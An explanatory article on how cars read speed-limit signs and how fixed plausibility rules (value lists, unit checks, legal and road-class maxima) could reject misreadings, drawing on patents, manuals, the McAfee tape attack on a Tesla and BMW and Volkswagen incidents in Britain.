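# Rule-based plausibility checks on recognized speed limits

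## How a car reads a speed limit and where a plausibility check fits

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance technology that uses a forward-facing camera to find and interpret road signs. Its most common use is to show the driver the current speed limit. Carmakers began selling it in 2008, and European Union law now requires a speed limit assistant in new cars.

A camera system may report 85 mph on a street with a 35 mph limit because glare spoils the image, the sign belongs to another road, or somebody has tampered with the sign. Researchers tampered with a 35 mph sign to test Mobileye's camera system in Tesla cars. A plausibility check is a fixed rule that accepts or rejects the reported limit by comparing it with other information, such as the law or the type of road, without examining the sign again.

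### The recognition chain

Recognition usually takes two stages, as Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues noted in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, a paper from the suppliers Siemens and VDO. A fast detector scans each camera frame for possible signs. A slower classifier then identifies each candidate or rejects it.

*Modular Traffic Signs Recognition Applied to On-Vehicle Real-Time Visual Detection* (Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues, 2009) describes an early prototype that searched grayscale video for circles (European signs) and rectangles (American ones). Inside each shape, the software separated the dark blobs that could be digits, and a small neural network identified each digit. The software then gave the whole sign a confidence value, which rose if the same sign appeared at nearly the same place in the next frames. After two or three such frames, the system validated the number.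 On about 150 minutes of French video with 281 speed limit signs, it got 250 right, missed 29 and validated a wrong number for 2.

Newer research systems keep this outline but use different components. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system built for Indian roads that runs a neural detector on every third frame, tracks each sign between frames, and sorts it into one of 41 sign types. The system stores the last five results for each sign and locks in a label only if it appears in at least three of them and has a high average confidence.

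Once the car has a speed value, called the reading, it still has to decide whether the sign applies to it. For example, a sign on an exit ramp may be visible to drivers who are staying on the motorway. One patent, *Method and device for recognizing traffic signs for a vehicle*, combines the location from the navigation system with what radar or lidar (laser ranging) detects, such as lane barriers or the position of the vehicle ahead, to estimate whether the sign is relevant to the roadway the car is on. The patent uses the word "plausibility" for this estimate, which does not take the number on the sign into account.

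Finally, the car uses the limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the approval rules for intelligent speed assistance, the EU's name for these systems. It requires every system to show the driver the limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the car's speed down to it. A driver can override the speed control with the accelerator. Some cruise controls also take the limit as their target speed. *Speed Assist*, a page from a 2018 Tesla Model 3 manual on ManualsLib, describes how the driver touches the speed limit on the screen to make it the set speed.

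A reading's speed authority is how far it can change the car's speed. The harm an error can do depends a good deal on this authority. If the system only restrains the car, a reading that is too high removes a protection but does not change the driver's own speed. A cruise control that adopts limits automatically could accelerate in response to the same reading.

The plausibility check runs after the car reads a speed limit and before the car uses it. It cannot catch a sign that the camera missed, because there is no reading to test, and missed signs are common. In a road test of work-zone signs, *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports one false detection and no speed limit sign read as the wrong number, but the system recognized only about 54% of the 39 signs.

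### Posted, default, maximum and advisory speeds

A rule that compares a reading with "the limit" has to specify which limit. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the national manual on road signs, and FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) keeps several kinds apart. (FHWA issued a revision in December 2025.)

The posted limit is the number on a sign that legally applies to the vehicle at that place. The default limit is the one the law sets for a type of road or area where no sign gives another. The American manual calls this a statutory speed limit and notes that signs do not necessarily display it. The EU regulation calls it the national speed limit. The legal maximum is the highest limit an authority may post in a country or state, or on a given class of road.

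A rule that confused the default limit with the legal maximum would reject correct readings. In Bahlmann and colleagues' model of German rules, any sign that ends a restriction returns an urban road to 50 km/h, but signs on urban roads may show anything from 5 to 60 km/h. A 60 sign in town is therefore possible, even though it is above the default limit.

An advisory speed is a recommendation based on the road's design and conditions, such as the speed shown with a sharp-curve warning. A camera system may detect the number on the sign even though it is not a speed limit.

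Default limits are hard for a camera to detect because there may be no number to read. The EU regulation distinguishes explicit signs, which show a value, from implicit ones, which show none or show a value struck through. In many European countries, the sign with a town's name is implicit because the urban default begins there. Volvo Cars' *Road Sign Information (RSI)*, a support page for the older V40, says that the system does not record such signs. The mapping company HERE makes a similar point about unsignposted limits in Highways News' *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers*, though it was announcing a map that fills the gap. Cars that have the default limit usually get it from a map, or by looking up the road class, the category the map assigns to the street, in a table of national rules.

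### The three parts of a rule

Any plausibility check comes down to its inputs, the condition it tests, and the action the car takes when the reading fails. Here is one in plain pseudocode, with the urban figure from Bahlmann and colleagues' German model:

```
INPUTS
    reading      speed value from the camera system, in km/h
    road_class   category of the road, from the map

IF road_class is "urban" AND reading > 60
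    discard the reading
    keep the limit already in force
ELSE
    pass the reading on to the display or cruise control
```

Suppose the camera system misreads a 40 sign in a city as 90. The condition is true, so the car discards the 90. If it had misread the sign as 60, the reading would have passed. If the map has no class for the street, the condition can never be true, and every reading passes. The value a car uses after rejecting a reading is called the fallback, and keeping the old limit is one possible fallback.

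Published designs do not always specify all three parts. *Method and device for traffic sign recognition* (Ewert, 2020), a Bosch patent for self-driving vehicles, describes a device that takes the recognized sign and the vehicle's position as inputs and checks whether the stored map has the same sign at that position. If it does, the device sends a confirmation signal. The patent's abstract does not specify what the vehicle should do if there is no match.

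A car that suppressed every speed limit reading its map did not confirm would fail the EU approval test. The test uses signs that are missing from the car's map, because the Commission wants cars to recognize temporary signs at roadworks. The car must show the correct value within two seconds of passing the sign.

Some systems weigh the map against the camera, which is a different thing from applying a fixed rule. In a patent application filed in 2011, Niem and Ibele let reliability factors for the two sources decide which value to show when they disagree. Bahlmann and colleagues combined both ideas. They multiplied the classifier's score for each possible sign by a weight that depended on the map:

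final score = classifier score × map weight

A sign that was impossible on that class of road got a weight of 0, which works exactly like a rule because the weighted score is 0 whatever the classifier's score. A sign that agreed with the map's limit got 1, and other permitted signs got 0.7. In the paper's example, a camera approached an 80 sign with off-center digits on a motorway where the map's limit was also 80. The classifier scored 60 at 0.50 and 80 at 0.45, so the camera alone would have reported 60. With the weights, 60 fell to 0.35 and 80 stayed at 0.45. The correction came from the 0.7 weight, not the zero weight, because the model permitted any limit from 60 upwards on a motorway. The paper gave this as an illustration and left measurement of the overall benefit to later work.

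### Why a confidence score cannot do the job

Some systems discard every reading with a low classifier score, which removes many false alarms. But the score only measures how well an image fits one of the sign types the classifier was trained on, compared with the others, and includes no information about the street.

A classifier can also assign high confidence to a wrong label. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested signs with stickers on them and reports confidence values for the wrong labels from about 23% to over 95%. The same error can occur without tampering. When Mishra and colleagues drove past signs unlike their training data, overall accuracy was 37%, compared with 75% in dense city traffic. The main failure was confident misclassification of unfamiliar signs, which the classifier had no reliable way to reject.

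Watching the sign for longer helps with flicker, and less with this. Mishra and colleagues tried locking in a label on confidence alone, without counting votes across frames. Accuracy fell from 75% to 63%, because the system committed itself to the first confident result, right or wrong. Counting votes repaired much of that. Yet they also point out that a system which gives the same wrong label every time scores 100% for consistency. (Their figures cover all kinds of traffic signs, so they are no estimate of how often a car misreads a speed limit.)

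A camera system can give the car the wrong speed limit even when it reads the sign correctly and its high confidence score is justified.

### Three kinds of wrong value

Owners' manuals are the best public source on how cars get speed limits wrong. In the cases they list, the car misreads a number, uses a sign that doesn't apply to it, or mistakes some other number for a speed limit.

A misread number occurs when the system reads the wrong value from a real speed limit sign that applies to the car. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* warns that the displayed limit may be too high or too low when the digits are hard to read, such as when they are blurred or on an electric sign. Both errors in Moutarde and colleagues' French test were misread numbers.

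A misapplied sign is one that the system reads correctly but that is meant for another lane, road or vehicle. Honda gives as examples signs at an exit or where a side road meets the main road. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* includes signs on a nearby road. Nissan tells owners of the 2025 Juke that the display may show a limit for another type of vehicle. In the American version of the prototype by Moutarde and colleagues, a second neural network examined the area above the digits to check that the sign was not a truck speed limit. Extra conditions on a limit cause similar problems, for instance when a small plate restricts it to certain hours or to wet weather.

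Errors can also come from how the system detects the car's own equipment. According to Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information*, the system may mistake a bicycle rack plugged into the trailer socket for a trailer and then show incorrect speed information.

A stray number comes from something that is not a speed limit sign. Kia mentions numbers and pictures on street signs, Nissan mentions speed stickers on the backs of buses and trucks, and Honda mentions signboards and structures of similar color or shape. An advisory speed also counts as a stray number. Kia's manual includes one case that fits none of the three categories neatly, in which the car reads the number on a minimum speed sign correctly but takes it for a maximum.

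A simple rule tests only the number, so it can catch a misreading that produces a limit no authority would post there. It will usually miss a misapplied sign, whose limit is normally lawful and ordinary because an authority did post it, a few meters away.

### The DaimlerChrysler patent of 1998

Using a map to help a camera recognize signs is an old idea. *Method for increasing the power of a traffic sign recognition system* (Janssen, Lindner and Ulmer, 2006), a US patent for DaimlerChrysler, goes back to a German filing of 14 November 1998. The invention could easily be mistaken for an early plausibility check.

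The system used map and traffic data mainly to guide its search for signs. If the map showed that the car was on a highway, the system looked for highway speed limit signs. Near a town, it looked for town boundary signs, which are rectangular and easily confused with advertising in black-and-white images. If a traffic information service reported fog or rain, the system raised the contrast of the images. The aim was to save computing power by doing extra processing only where recognition was likely to be difficult.

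The patent's description, though not its legal claims, also has the display drop a sign after the car has covered a set distance. Janssen and colleagues explain that in Germany a change of street implicitly lifts a limit, and that authorities must repeat limits at least every 3 km. The patent's system could also store the signs along a route and alert the driver on a later trip if one had moved, appeared or vanished.

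None of these steps checks whether the recognized limit is plausible. If the classifier had confidently read 120 on a village street, nothing in the patent would have stopped the car from displaying it. The only safeguard at that point was a confidence test. When the classifier could not identify the number with enough confidence, the display showed the driver the original camera image of that part of the sign.

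### What the evidence consists of

Carmakers rarely publish their rules, so most of what anyone outside can know comes from patents, owners' manuals, company statements and road tests.

Patents describe mechanisms in the most detail, but a patent's owner need never build the invention, and one that does reach a car may have been changed. The DaimlerChrysler patent is good evidence that engineers had thought of expiring limits by 1998, but it doesn't establish whether any Mercedes used them.

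A manual describes a real product, but not its internal workings. It lists the conditions in which the system may fail, but not how often it fails, and the list may be incomplete. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, in the current Model Y manual, states that its list is not exhaustive. Carmakers also have legal reasons to warn of more problems than they expect. Company statements can confirm that a feature exists, but they often come from a firm with something to sell.

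In the EU's road test of up to 400 km, the system must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. The European Commission counts only signs in good condition and in clear view, so vandalized signs are excluded. The test covers only the result, and manufacturers choose the method. When a car passes a sign and the displayed limit stays the same, an observer cannot tell whether the camera missed the sign or a rule discarded the reading.

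## The altered 35 mph sign and how Mobileye and Tesla responded

In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign had led a Tesla's camera system to read 85 (*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*, a blog post by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi). When the driver switched on cruise control, the car began to accelerate toward that speed. Mobileye, the Israeli company that made the camera system, defended it to several news outlets and said unusually directly how much checking it thought a driver-assistance system needed.

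### From a webcam to a Tesla

The project took 18 months and began in a laboratory. The team first reproduced published attacks on image classifiers, in which a small change to a picture or an object makes the software misclassify it. The team put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier connected to a webcam labeled it an "Added Lane" sign. It then moved on to speed limit signs because, by its account, some cars already used speed limits to control the vehicle, but none yet used stop signs that way.

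The webcam classifier recognized a 35 mph sign with 95.93% confidence, and it still gave the right answer when the testers covered part of a sign or put stickers in random places. Stickers in carefully chosen places, however, made it read 35 as 45. The same attack worked on three well-known image-recognition networks, Inception-V3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

McAfee reports the 45 mph reading only for the laboratory classifiers, although Mind Matters' commentary on the test, *McAfee*, includes it among the errors of the Tesla's camera. The reading still matters for plausibility checks because 45 mph, unlike 85 mph, is an ordinary limit on American roads.

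The team next tested whether the attack would work on a commercial system whose inner workings it could not see. It used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip and camera. Four stickers on a 35 mph sign produced a reading of 85 almost immediately. The testers then removed stickers to find when the attack would fail, but the dashboard kept showing 85. They ended with one piece of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

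According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the team tested various sticker designs on the Model X 125 times over four days. With the single strip of tape, the camera system read 85 in 25 of 43 tests, or 58%.

### How the reading reached the cruise control

The researchers learned from an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes how a misread speed limit could change the car's speed as well as the number on the dashboard. Tesla had introduced Speed Assist, which displays the speed limit, in 2014. In a later release note, Tesla told drivers that they could "immediately adjust your set speed to the speed determined by Speed Assist." The adjustment worked through Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for vehicles ahead.

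In McAfee's video, as Stumpf (2020) describes it in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, the car rolls slowly past the altered sign, and an 85 appears on the instrument cluster. The driver then turns on the cruise control, and the car immediately starts to speed up. McAfee says the acceleration seemed possible only when the driver engaged the system by double-tapping the cruise control lever. But a McAfee spokesperson told The Register that once the camera had misread the sign, the cruise control took the wrong target speed every time.

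The testers braked at about 50 mph, according to The Register, long before the car reached 85. The headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) therefore overstates the demonstration, since 50 mph was the difference between the real limit and the new target, not how much the car sped up.

Nobody outside the two companies knows why the sequence mattered. Povolny told the news site Vox, in a comment that Ratchet+Wrench (2020) reprinted, that the system was proprietary and that his team could not explain the effect. The sequence limits what the test established, because McAfee does not report that a Tesla already cruising at 35 mph would speed up by itself on passing the altered sign.

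The 2016 Tesla was one of the cars in which the driver confirms the set speed, but this confirmation was weak. The same double tap switched on cruise control and accepted the speed, so a driver who did it from habit could accept 85 mph without looking at the display.

Any checks that Mobileye and Tesla had built into the car did not stop the 85 mph reading under these conditions. This rules out a fixed cap below 85 mph, because a cap checks only the number itself. Whether a rule based on the legal maximum would have stopped the reading depends on which maximum the rule uses. The car could still have had a rule based on a map, because Mind Matters places the demonstration on a test track, and the map may have had no data for it.

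### Disclosure and the companies' responses

McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October 2019. It says it gave the companies 90 days, but it published on 19 February 2020, more than four months later. According to McAfee, both companies were interested and grateful, but neither had expressed any current plans to address the problem on the existing platform. Neither company announced a fix for cars on that platform when it later responded to the press coverage.

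Tesla made no public statement and did not answer requests for comment from MIT Technology Review or Bloomberg, whose report ran in Fortune as *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020). MIT Technology Review nevertheless reports that Tesla had acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. McAfee says only that Tesla had expressed no plans to fix it, which is not necessarily a refusal. McAfee's version is safer to rely on because the MIT Technology Review article does not quote Tesla directly.

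Tesla had limited commercial reason to act. It had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed limit signs when McAfee published its findings. Stumpf estimated from sales figures that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera. Their owners could not simply upgrade to a newer camera system because the hardware was too different.

The news site Electrek thought the problem was harder to fix than earlier security flaws that Tesla had quickly repaired with software updates, because a repair basically required better image recognition. Correcting the misreading does require that, but a plausibility check would have stopped the cruise control from using the misread number, which takes far less computing power than a new classifier. It is unclear from outside whether Tesla's software could have intercepted the number between the camera and the cruise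 control on those cars.

Mobileye told McAfee that more recent versions of its camera system handled such cases. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* has the fullest version of Mobileye's statement to the press. The company argued that a person could also misread the altered sign as 85. It added that regulators set the fonts on traffic signs, so developers of driver assistance focus on harder problems. It said it had designed this system to support human drivers, not for autonomous driving, and that autonomous vehicles would also use other sources, such as crowdsourced mapping, to confirm the camera's readings.

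A crowdsourced map combines observations from many cars, so if a thousand cars have recorded a 35 mph limit on a street and one car then reads 85, the disagreement is easy to detect. Mobileye described something close to a plausibility check, but as a feature of future autonomous cars. In its statement, it did not mention such a check in the system that McAfee tested. Beene notes that manufacturers were also adding map data to their systems at the time, but does not name the manufacturers.

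McAfee's own retest gives some support to Mobileye's claim about newer cameras. The team tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, and the altered sign did not appear to fool it. But the post describes this testing as "very limited" and gives neither the make of the car nor the number of attempts. The tape had fooled the old camera in only 58% of runs, so two or three failures to fool the new one would be weak evidence that it was better. Even if nothing had changed, the tape would fail twice in a row about 18% of the time and three times in a row about 7% of the time (0.42³ ≈ 0.07).

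Even a thorough retest would not reveal how Mobileye had solved the problem. A system with a better classifier would display 35, but so might one that misread the sign as 85, rejected that value and used the map's speed limit instead. Mobileye did not say which of these changes it had made, if either.

### Would a driver have made the same mistake?

Mobileye's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not regard the test as an adversarial attack because stickers on traffic signs "can confuse a human eye." This is partly an argument about definitions, since an adversarial example is usually a change that fools a machine while a person still sees the object correctly. If people also see 85, the tape has produced a forged 85 mph sign, which the camera reads as a person would.

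Gizmodo replied that this might hold for the stickers that obscured the number but not necessarily for the tape. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* said that no sober person with normal sight would take the sign for anything but 35. McAfee's researchers reported that many people who saw the sign did not realize anyone had altered it. This informal observation is suggestive, but neither McAfee nor Mobileye offered a measurement of what drivers read at speed.

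The more serious problem with Mobileye's argument is that almost no driver who read 85 on a 35 mph street would drive that fast. Brendan Dixon, writing for Mind Matters, asks whether such a driver would accelerate to 85 on a road full of driveways, stop lights and intersections. He adds that in many states the police could ticket the driver for unsafe driving even if the sign appeared to allow the speed. Jalopnik argues that even if somebody put a real 85 mph sign on a busy city street, nearly all drivers would at least consider that it might be a mistake.

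A driver reads the number on a speed limit sign and also judges whether it makes sense for the road. Mobileye compared its camera with a person only on reading the number. The 2016 Tesla apparently had no working way to judge whether the number made sense, at least in the test conditions. A plausibility check is meant to make that judgment.

Dixon concludes, more pessimistically, that machines without a human mind will always risk obvious mistakes and should remain assistants. But preventing this particular mistake does not take a human mind. Rejecting 85 mph on a street that the map classes as residential requires only a correct road class and a sensible threshold, not an understanding of driveways and intersections. Common sense has the advantage on roads that the map describes wrongly, or where the rule permits an unsafe speed.

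The laboratory result shows how small an advantage a driver or a plausibility rule can have over the camera. A person who misread 35 as 45 might well drive at 45, because many similar streets have that limit, so Mobileye's comparison between camera and driver is much stronger in this case. A rule that checked only whether 45 was a possible limit would also accept the misreading.

Mobileye also argued that a human driver was supposed to be in charge. This is reasonable for a system that only displays the limit, since the driver can ignore an implausible number, but less convincing once the number can become the car's set speed. But Mobileye supplied the camera system and Tesla decided what the cruise control would do with its output, so either company could have added a check. Tesla did not comment publicly.

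### How large the danger was

McAfee itself did not present the test as an emergency, calling the work "highly academic at this time" in its post. Povolny told Beene that attackers were unlikely to try it before truly autonomous vehicles existed. The researchers told The Register that a crash was improbable because the driver would probably notice the rapid acceleration and brake or switch off the cruise control, and collision avoidance or the system's following distance might also help. Stumpf points out that the cruise control gave priority to a vehicle ahead, so the tape could not make the car drive into stopped traffic.

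These are good reasons to think the demonstrated attack would rarely hurt anyone, but they depend on an attentive driver. Gizmodo's reporter noted that drivers of partly automated cars have not always been attentive. Jason Levine, executive director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told CBS News that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the feature could endanger everyone on the road.

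In Beene's report, Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, raised the different objection that an attacker can fool a car by changing an object beside the road, without access to the car's computers. She wanted autonomous cars to pass a "vision test" before being allowed on the road. Jalopnik added that rust, ordinary wear or debris could alter a sign much as a vandal would. If so, a low probability of attack does not mean a low probability of this kind of error, although McAfee tested only deliberate changes.

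The number of cars at risk is also uncertain. McAfee's post mentions over 40 million vehicles, but that figure covers all versions of Mobileye's camera system, and the test covered two Tesla models with one version, the EyeQ3. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also sold cars with the EyeQ3, according to Stumpf, who found no sign that anyone had repeated the test on them.

In *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign*, Brad Templeton, who blogs about self-driving cars as brad (2020), thought the press had exaggerated the story and that the attack was unlikely to cause any danger. The discussion under the post turned to whether maps could be trusted to catch such errors. One commenter argued that maps are often wrong, and that false data in a central map could affect many cars in many places at once, whereas an altered sign affects only the cars that pass it. Templeton replied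 that a mapmaker can send cars down the street again to confirm the map, and that differences between a detailed map and the street are obvious. The commenter also argued, without relying on maps, that even if a sign does read 85, a self-driving car should not be doing 85 on most roads.

### What Tesla's documents say about signs and maps

Tesla had already described a comparison with stored data before McAfee's disclosure. In a 2017 Model S manual, Tesla wrote that Speed Assist determines the limit by comparing the signs the camera detects "against GPS data", which in practice means looking up the limit for the car's position. But Tesla noted in the same passage that the cameras could not yet detect speed limit signs and that it expected to add the function in a later update. Tesla had replaced Mobileye's system with its own by then, so the comparison was a plan for the newer cars, and the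 manual is not evidence of how the 2016 cars with Mobileye cameras worked.

The manual also doesn't specify what Speed Assist would do if a sign and the stored limit disagreed. It could use the sign, use the map, or show nothing. The manual gives only one specific example of uncertainty, which is that the instrument panel may stop showing a limit if some time has passed since the last sign. Such a rule would eventually remove an old 85 mph reading, but it wouldn't prevent the system from accepting a new one.

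Tesla added sign reading to its own camera system in August 2020, six months after McAfee's post. Electrek's *Tesla releases new software update to visually detect speed limit signs* (2020) quotes the release notes for version 2020.36, according to which the cameras would detect signs "to improve the accuracy of speed limit data on local roads" and the car would use the detected limit for its speed warning. Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.36* lists the feature for cars with Hardware 3, a later generation of Tesla's computer, so the update did not change how the 2016 cars read signs.

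The wording suggests that Tesla used signs to correct its stored limits. A plausibility check does nearly the reverse, using stored data to decide whether to reject a sign. A car might do both, letting a sign change 35 to 45 but not to 85, but the release notes do not mention any such boundary. According to the notes, drivers could still tap the speed limit on the screen to make it the cruise control's set speed, so a misread sign could presumably reach the cruise control again if the driver accepted it. In October of that year, *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) reported that a British YouTube channel had changed a Model 3's speed limit with fake signs.

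Tesla's online Model 3 manual, as of July 2026, still describes the same tap to change the set speed. It lists both hidden signs and outdated map data as causes of wrong limits, which confirms that the system uses both signs and maps, but it does not explain which takes precedence. It also warns that the car may miscalculate which road it is on, for instance by placing itself on a controlled-access highway when it is on a nearby surface street. This error would also weaken a map-based plausibility check, because the check would apply the highway's higher threshold to a sign on the street.

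One sentence in the 2026 manual could refer to a plausibility check. The car may show no limit and give no warnings when the system is "uncertain that an acquired speed limit is accurate." Tesla does not say what causes this uncertainty. It could be an implausible value, a blurred image, or a conflict between the sign and the map. The 2017 manual has the same phrase but includes the example about the age of the last sign, which the later text omits. The manual also tells drivers not to rely on Speed Assist to determine the right speed, leaving the final judgment to them, much as Mobileye did in 2020.

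Neither company is known to have said that it added a rule against implausible values after the McAfee test. Mobileye's comments to the press do not mention one, and neither do Tesla's 2020.36 release notes or its 2026 manual. Such a rule could still exist in Mobileye's later cameras or Tesla's later updates, since neither company has to announce the change and drivers would be unlikely to notice it.

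## Rules on legal maxima and valid numbers

The simplest plausibility checks test the number itself or compare it with the law. They don't need information about earlier signs or the surroundings, and most of their data fits in a small table. Two wrong readings make good test cases. McAfee's tape caused an American 35 mph sign to be read as 85 mph. The Ojo-Yoshida Report's *BMW Fiasco* describes a BMW X5 that tried to accelerate to 110 mph after a wrong reading in an English village with a 30 mph limit.

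### Four rules and the data they need

A value-set rule rejects a number that no authority would put on a speed limit sign. The American sign manual requires multiples of 5 mph, and limits on British public roads normally run from 20 to 70 mph in steps of 10. The weakest version of the rule tests only the step. It would reject 37, but few cameras would produce that number, because a classifier that sorts signs into fixed types has no type for it. A system that recognizes each digit separately, like the French prototype by Moutarde and colleagues, could produce it. The step test also can't catch a misread first digit, because changing the 3 in 35 still leaves a multiple of 5.

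A list of the limits actually in use is a stronger check than a legal maximum because it can also reject readings that are too low. A camera system sold across Europe presumably has to recognize every limit posted in any European country, so it can output 110 in a country that has no such sign. A list for the current country would remove that reading. Colin Barnden, an analyst at Semicast Research, told The Ojo-Yoshida Report that his car once showed 5 mph on a British motorway with a 70 mph limit and kept showing it for perhaps 30 miles, until it passed another speed limit sign. A list of British limits would have rejected the 5, which a rule about maximum speeds would accept.

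A unit rule tests whether the number is plausible in miles or kilometers per hour. Speed limit signs in Britain and the United States normally show no unit, so the car has to infer it from the country. The rule rejects a reading if the country uses mph and only km/h countries post that number. This works for high numbers such as 90, 100, 110 and 130, which are ordinary limits in km/h but impossible on British roads. Lower numbers such as 30, 50 and 60 are common in both units, so the rule cannot detect when the car has inferred the wrong one. For example, a car that interpreted a French 50 sign as 50 mph would aim for about 80 km/h.

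Converting the suspicious number instead of rejecting it would have been a mistake in the Essex case. A speed of 110 km/h is about 68 mph, which is just under the British maximum, so the converted value would have passed the next test despite being more than twice the village's limit.

A maximum rule rejects a reading above the legal maximum for the country or state. Britain has a single maximum, 70 mph. The United States has no federal maximum. Congress set one of 55 mph in the mid-1970s to save energy, loosened it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine. A national rule there has to use the highest limit posted by any state, 85 mph. A state rule requires the car's position and a table of state maxima. In 2020 these ranged from 55 mph in Washington, DC, to 85 mph in Texas, and 70 mph was the most common, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's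 *Texas has the Highest Speed Limit for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2020).

The choice of area matters just as much in Europe. Wikiwand's *Texas State Highway 130* lists limits of 140 km/h in Poland and Bulgaria and 150 km/h on a single Czech motorway. A single ceiling for the whole continent would have to be 150 km/h, and a bare 110 would pass the check. Germany has roads with no maximum, so a rule there would have to use the highest number shown on German signs.

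The last rule checks the reading against the maximum for the class of road. It needs the car's position, a map that gives the road class, and a table of maxima by class. The National Motorists Association, an American drivers' group, publishes such a table. It lists 75 mph for rural interstates in Colorado and 65 for urban ones, so a reading of 70 on an interstate through Denver would pass the state rule and fail this one. The table has separate figures for trucks (55 mph in California, where cars may do 70 on rural interstates), so the rule also needs the type of vehicle.

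The table below shows how the two readings fare.

| Rule | Rejects a reading if | Data needed | 110 in Essex | 85 on a 35 mph US street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | it is not a multiple of 5 (US) or 10 (UK) | country | passes | passes |
| Value list | the country posts no such limit | country, list of values | fails | passes |
| Unit | only countries with the other unit post it | country, unit, lists for both units | fails | passes |
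| National maximum | it is above the country's highest limit | country, one number | fails | passes |
| State maximum | it is above the state's highest limit | position, table of states | does not apply | fails, except in Texas |
| Road-class maximum | it is above the highest limit for that class | position, map, table of classes | fails | fails |

### 110 mph in an Essex village

The X5's Speed Limit Assist could adopt a detected limit as the car's target speed. On a village road in Essex, the system detected a limit of 110 mph, and the car accelerated toward it without asking the driver to confirm. The Sunday Times first reported the incident. BMW told the driver that there was "no fault with the car" and that the sensor had been "picking up writing or numbers on the side of the road." In a public statement quoted by The Ojo-Yoshida Report, BMW called the feature a driver aid and said the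 driver remained responsible for keeping to the limit.

A more detailed account appears in *Drivers who speed will be slowed down by EU car tech*, a discussion on a British forum for Mazda MX-5 owners. One post seems to be by the X5's driver, though nothing in the thread proves it. According to the post, the car suddenly accelerated from 30 mph, the driver braked hard, and the same thing happened a few days later. The driver then noticed the 110 on the display and later found other places where the car showed 90 or 100. The dealer found no fault but reproduced the problem in its managing director's X7. The driver could make the error appear and disappear by moving the front wheels six inches to one side, and insists that there was no stray sign for the camera to misread.

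BMW and the driver may never agree about what the camera detected, but that hardly matters for a plausibility check. No British road has a speed limit of 110, so the car could have rejected the number based only on the country it was in, whether the number came from a house number, a damaged sign or a software fault. BMW's answer is therefore unsatisfying even if it is accurate, because it explains where the number came from but not why the car acted on it.

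Barnden pointed out to The Ojo-Yoshida Report that Germany has signs for 110 km/h, and concluded that the system could not distinguish mph from km/h. The other excessive readings in these British reports fit his theory. The driver's 90 and 100 are ordinary limits in km/h. So is 130, which a Jaguar displayed on Chiswick High Street in London, according to a Top Gear article quoted in the forum thread. This is some evidence for his theory, but a classifier that had types for all those signs would make the same errors without confusing the units.

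Volkswagen had the same problem as BMW. Business Insider, also relaying a report from The Times, describes a Tiguan whose adaptive cruise control registered a 100 mph limit on a 30 mph street in England and began to accelerate. A simple check against the British maximum would have rejected that reading too.

Such readings still occur. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organization, drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for just over 4,500 miles and recorded what each displayed whenever the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three showed limits that are not legal in the UK, including multiple instances of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Checking readings against a list of the six legal values would have removed all of these.

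This is the best public evidence on whether cars have value-set and maximum rules. At least, none of the three applied an effective one before displaying a limit. A carmaker could still put a rule between the display and the cruise control, where Thatcham's observers would not have seen it work. Autocar reports Thatcham's warning that implausible limits could cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car with adaptive cruise control, but the warning does not show whether or how often this has happened.

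Neither Autocar nor Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports what share of the errors were impossible numbers, so readers can't tell how much a rule would have helped. The BMW showed the right limit after 90.3% of changes and the Tesla after 82.6%, but Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually only 10 mph out, while the BMW's errors were much larger. Rules about legal maxima would probably help a car with rare, large errors more than one with frequent, small ones. Auto Express suggests reprogramming cars to reject readings never seen in the UK, such as 100 mph.

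### 85 mph and the Texas toll road

The altered American sign is a harder case because 85 mph is a real limit. Only one road has it, the southern part of State Highway 130, a toll road outside Austin. The section's operator, the SH 130 Concession Company, lists the limit as 85 mph and calls it the highest in the nation. The limit was still in force in the fall of 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Want To Drive America's Fastest Speed Limit?*, and SlashGear's *Here's Where You Can Find The Fastest Speed Limit Sign In America* had found no evidence in June that Texas planned to change it.

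Any nationwide maximum had to allow 85 mph because 41 miles of toll road in one state had that limit. To catch the mistaken reading of 85, a carmaker had to know at least which state the car was in, since no other state allowed more than 80 mph in 2020.

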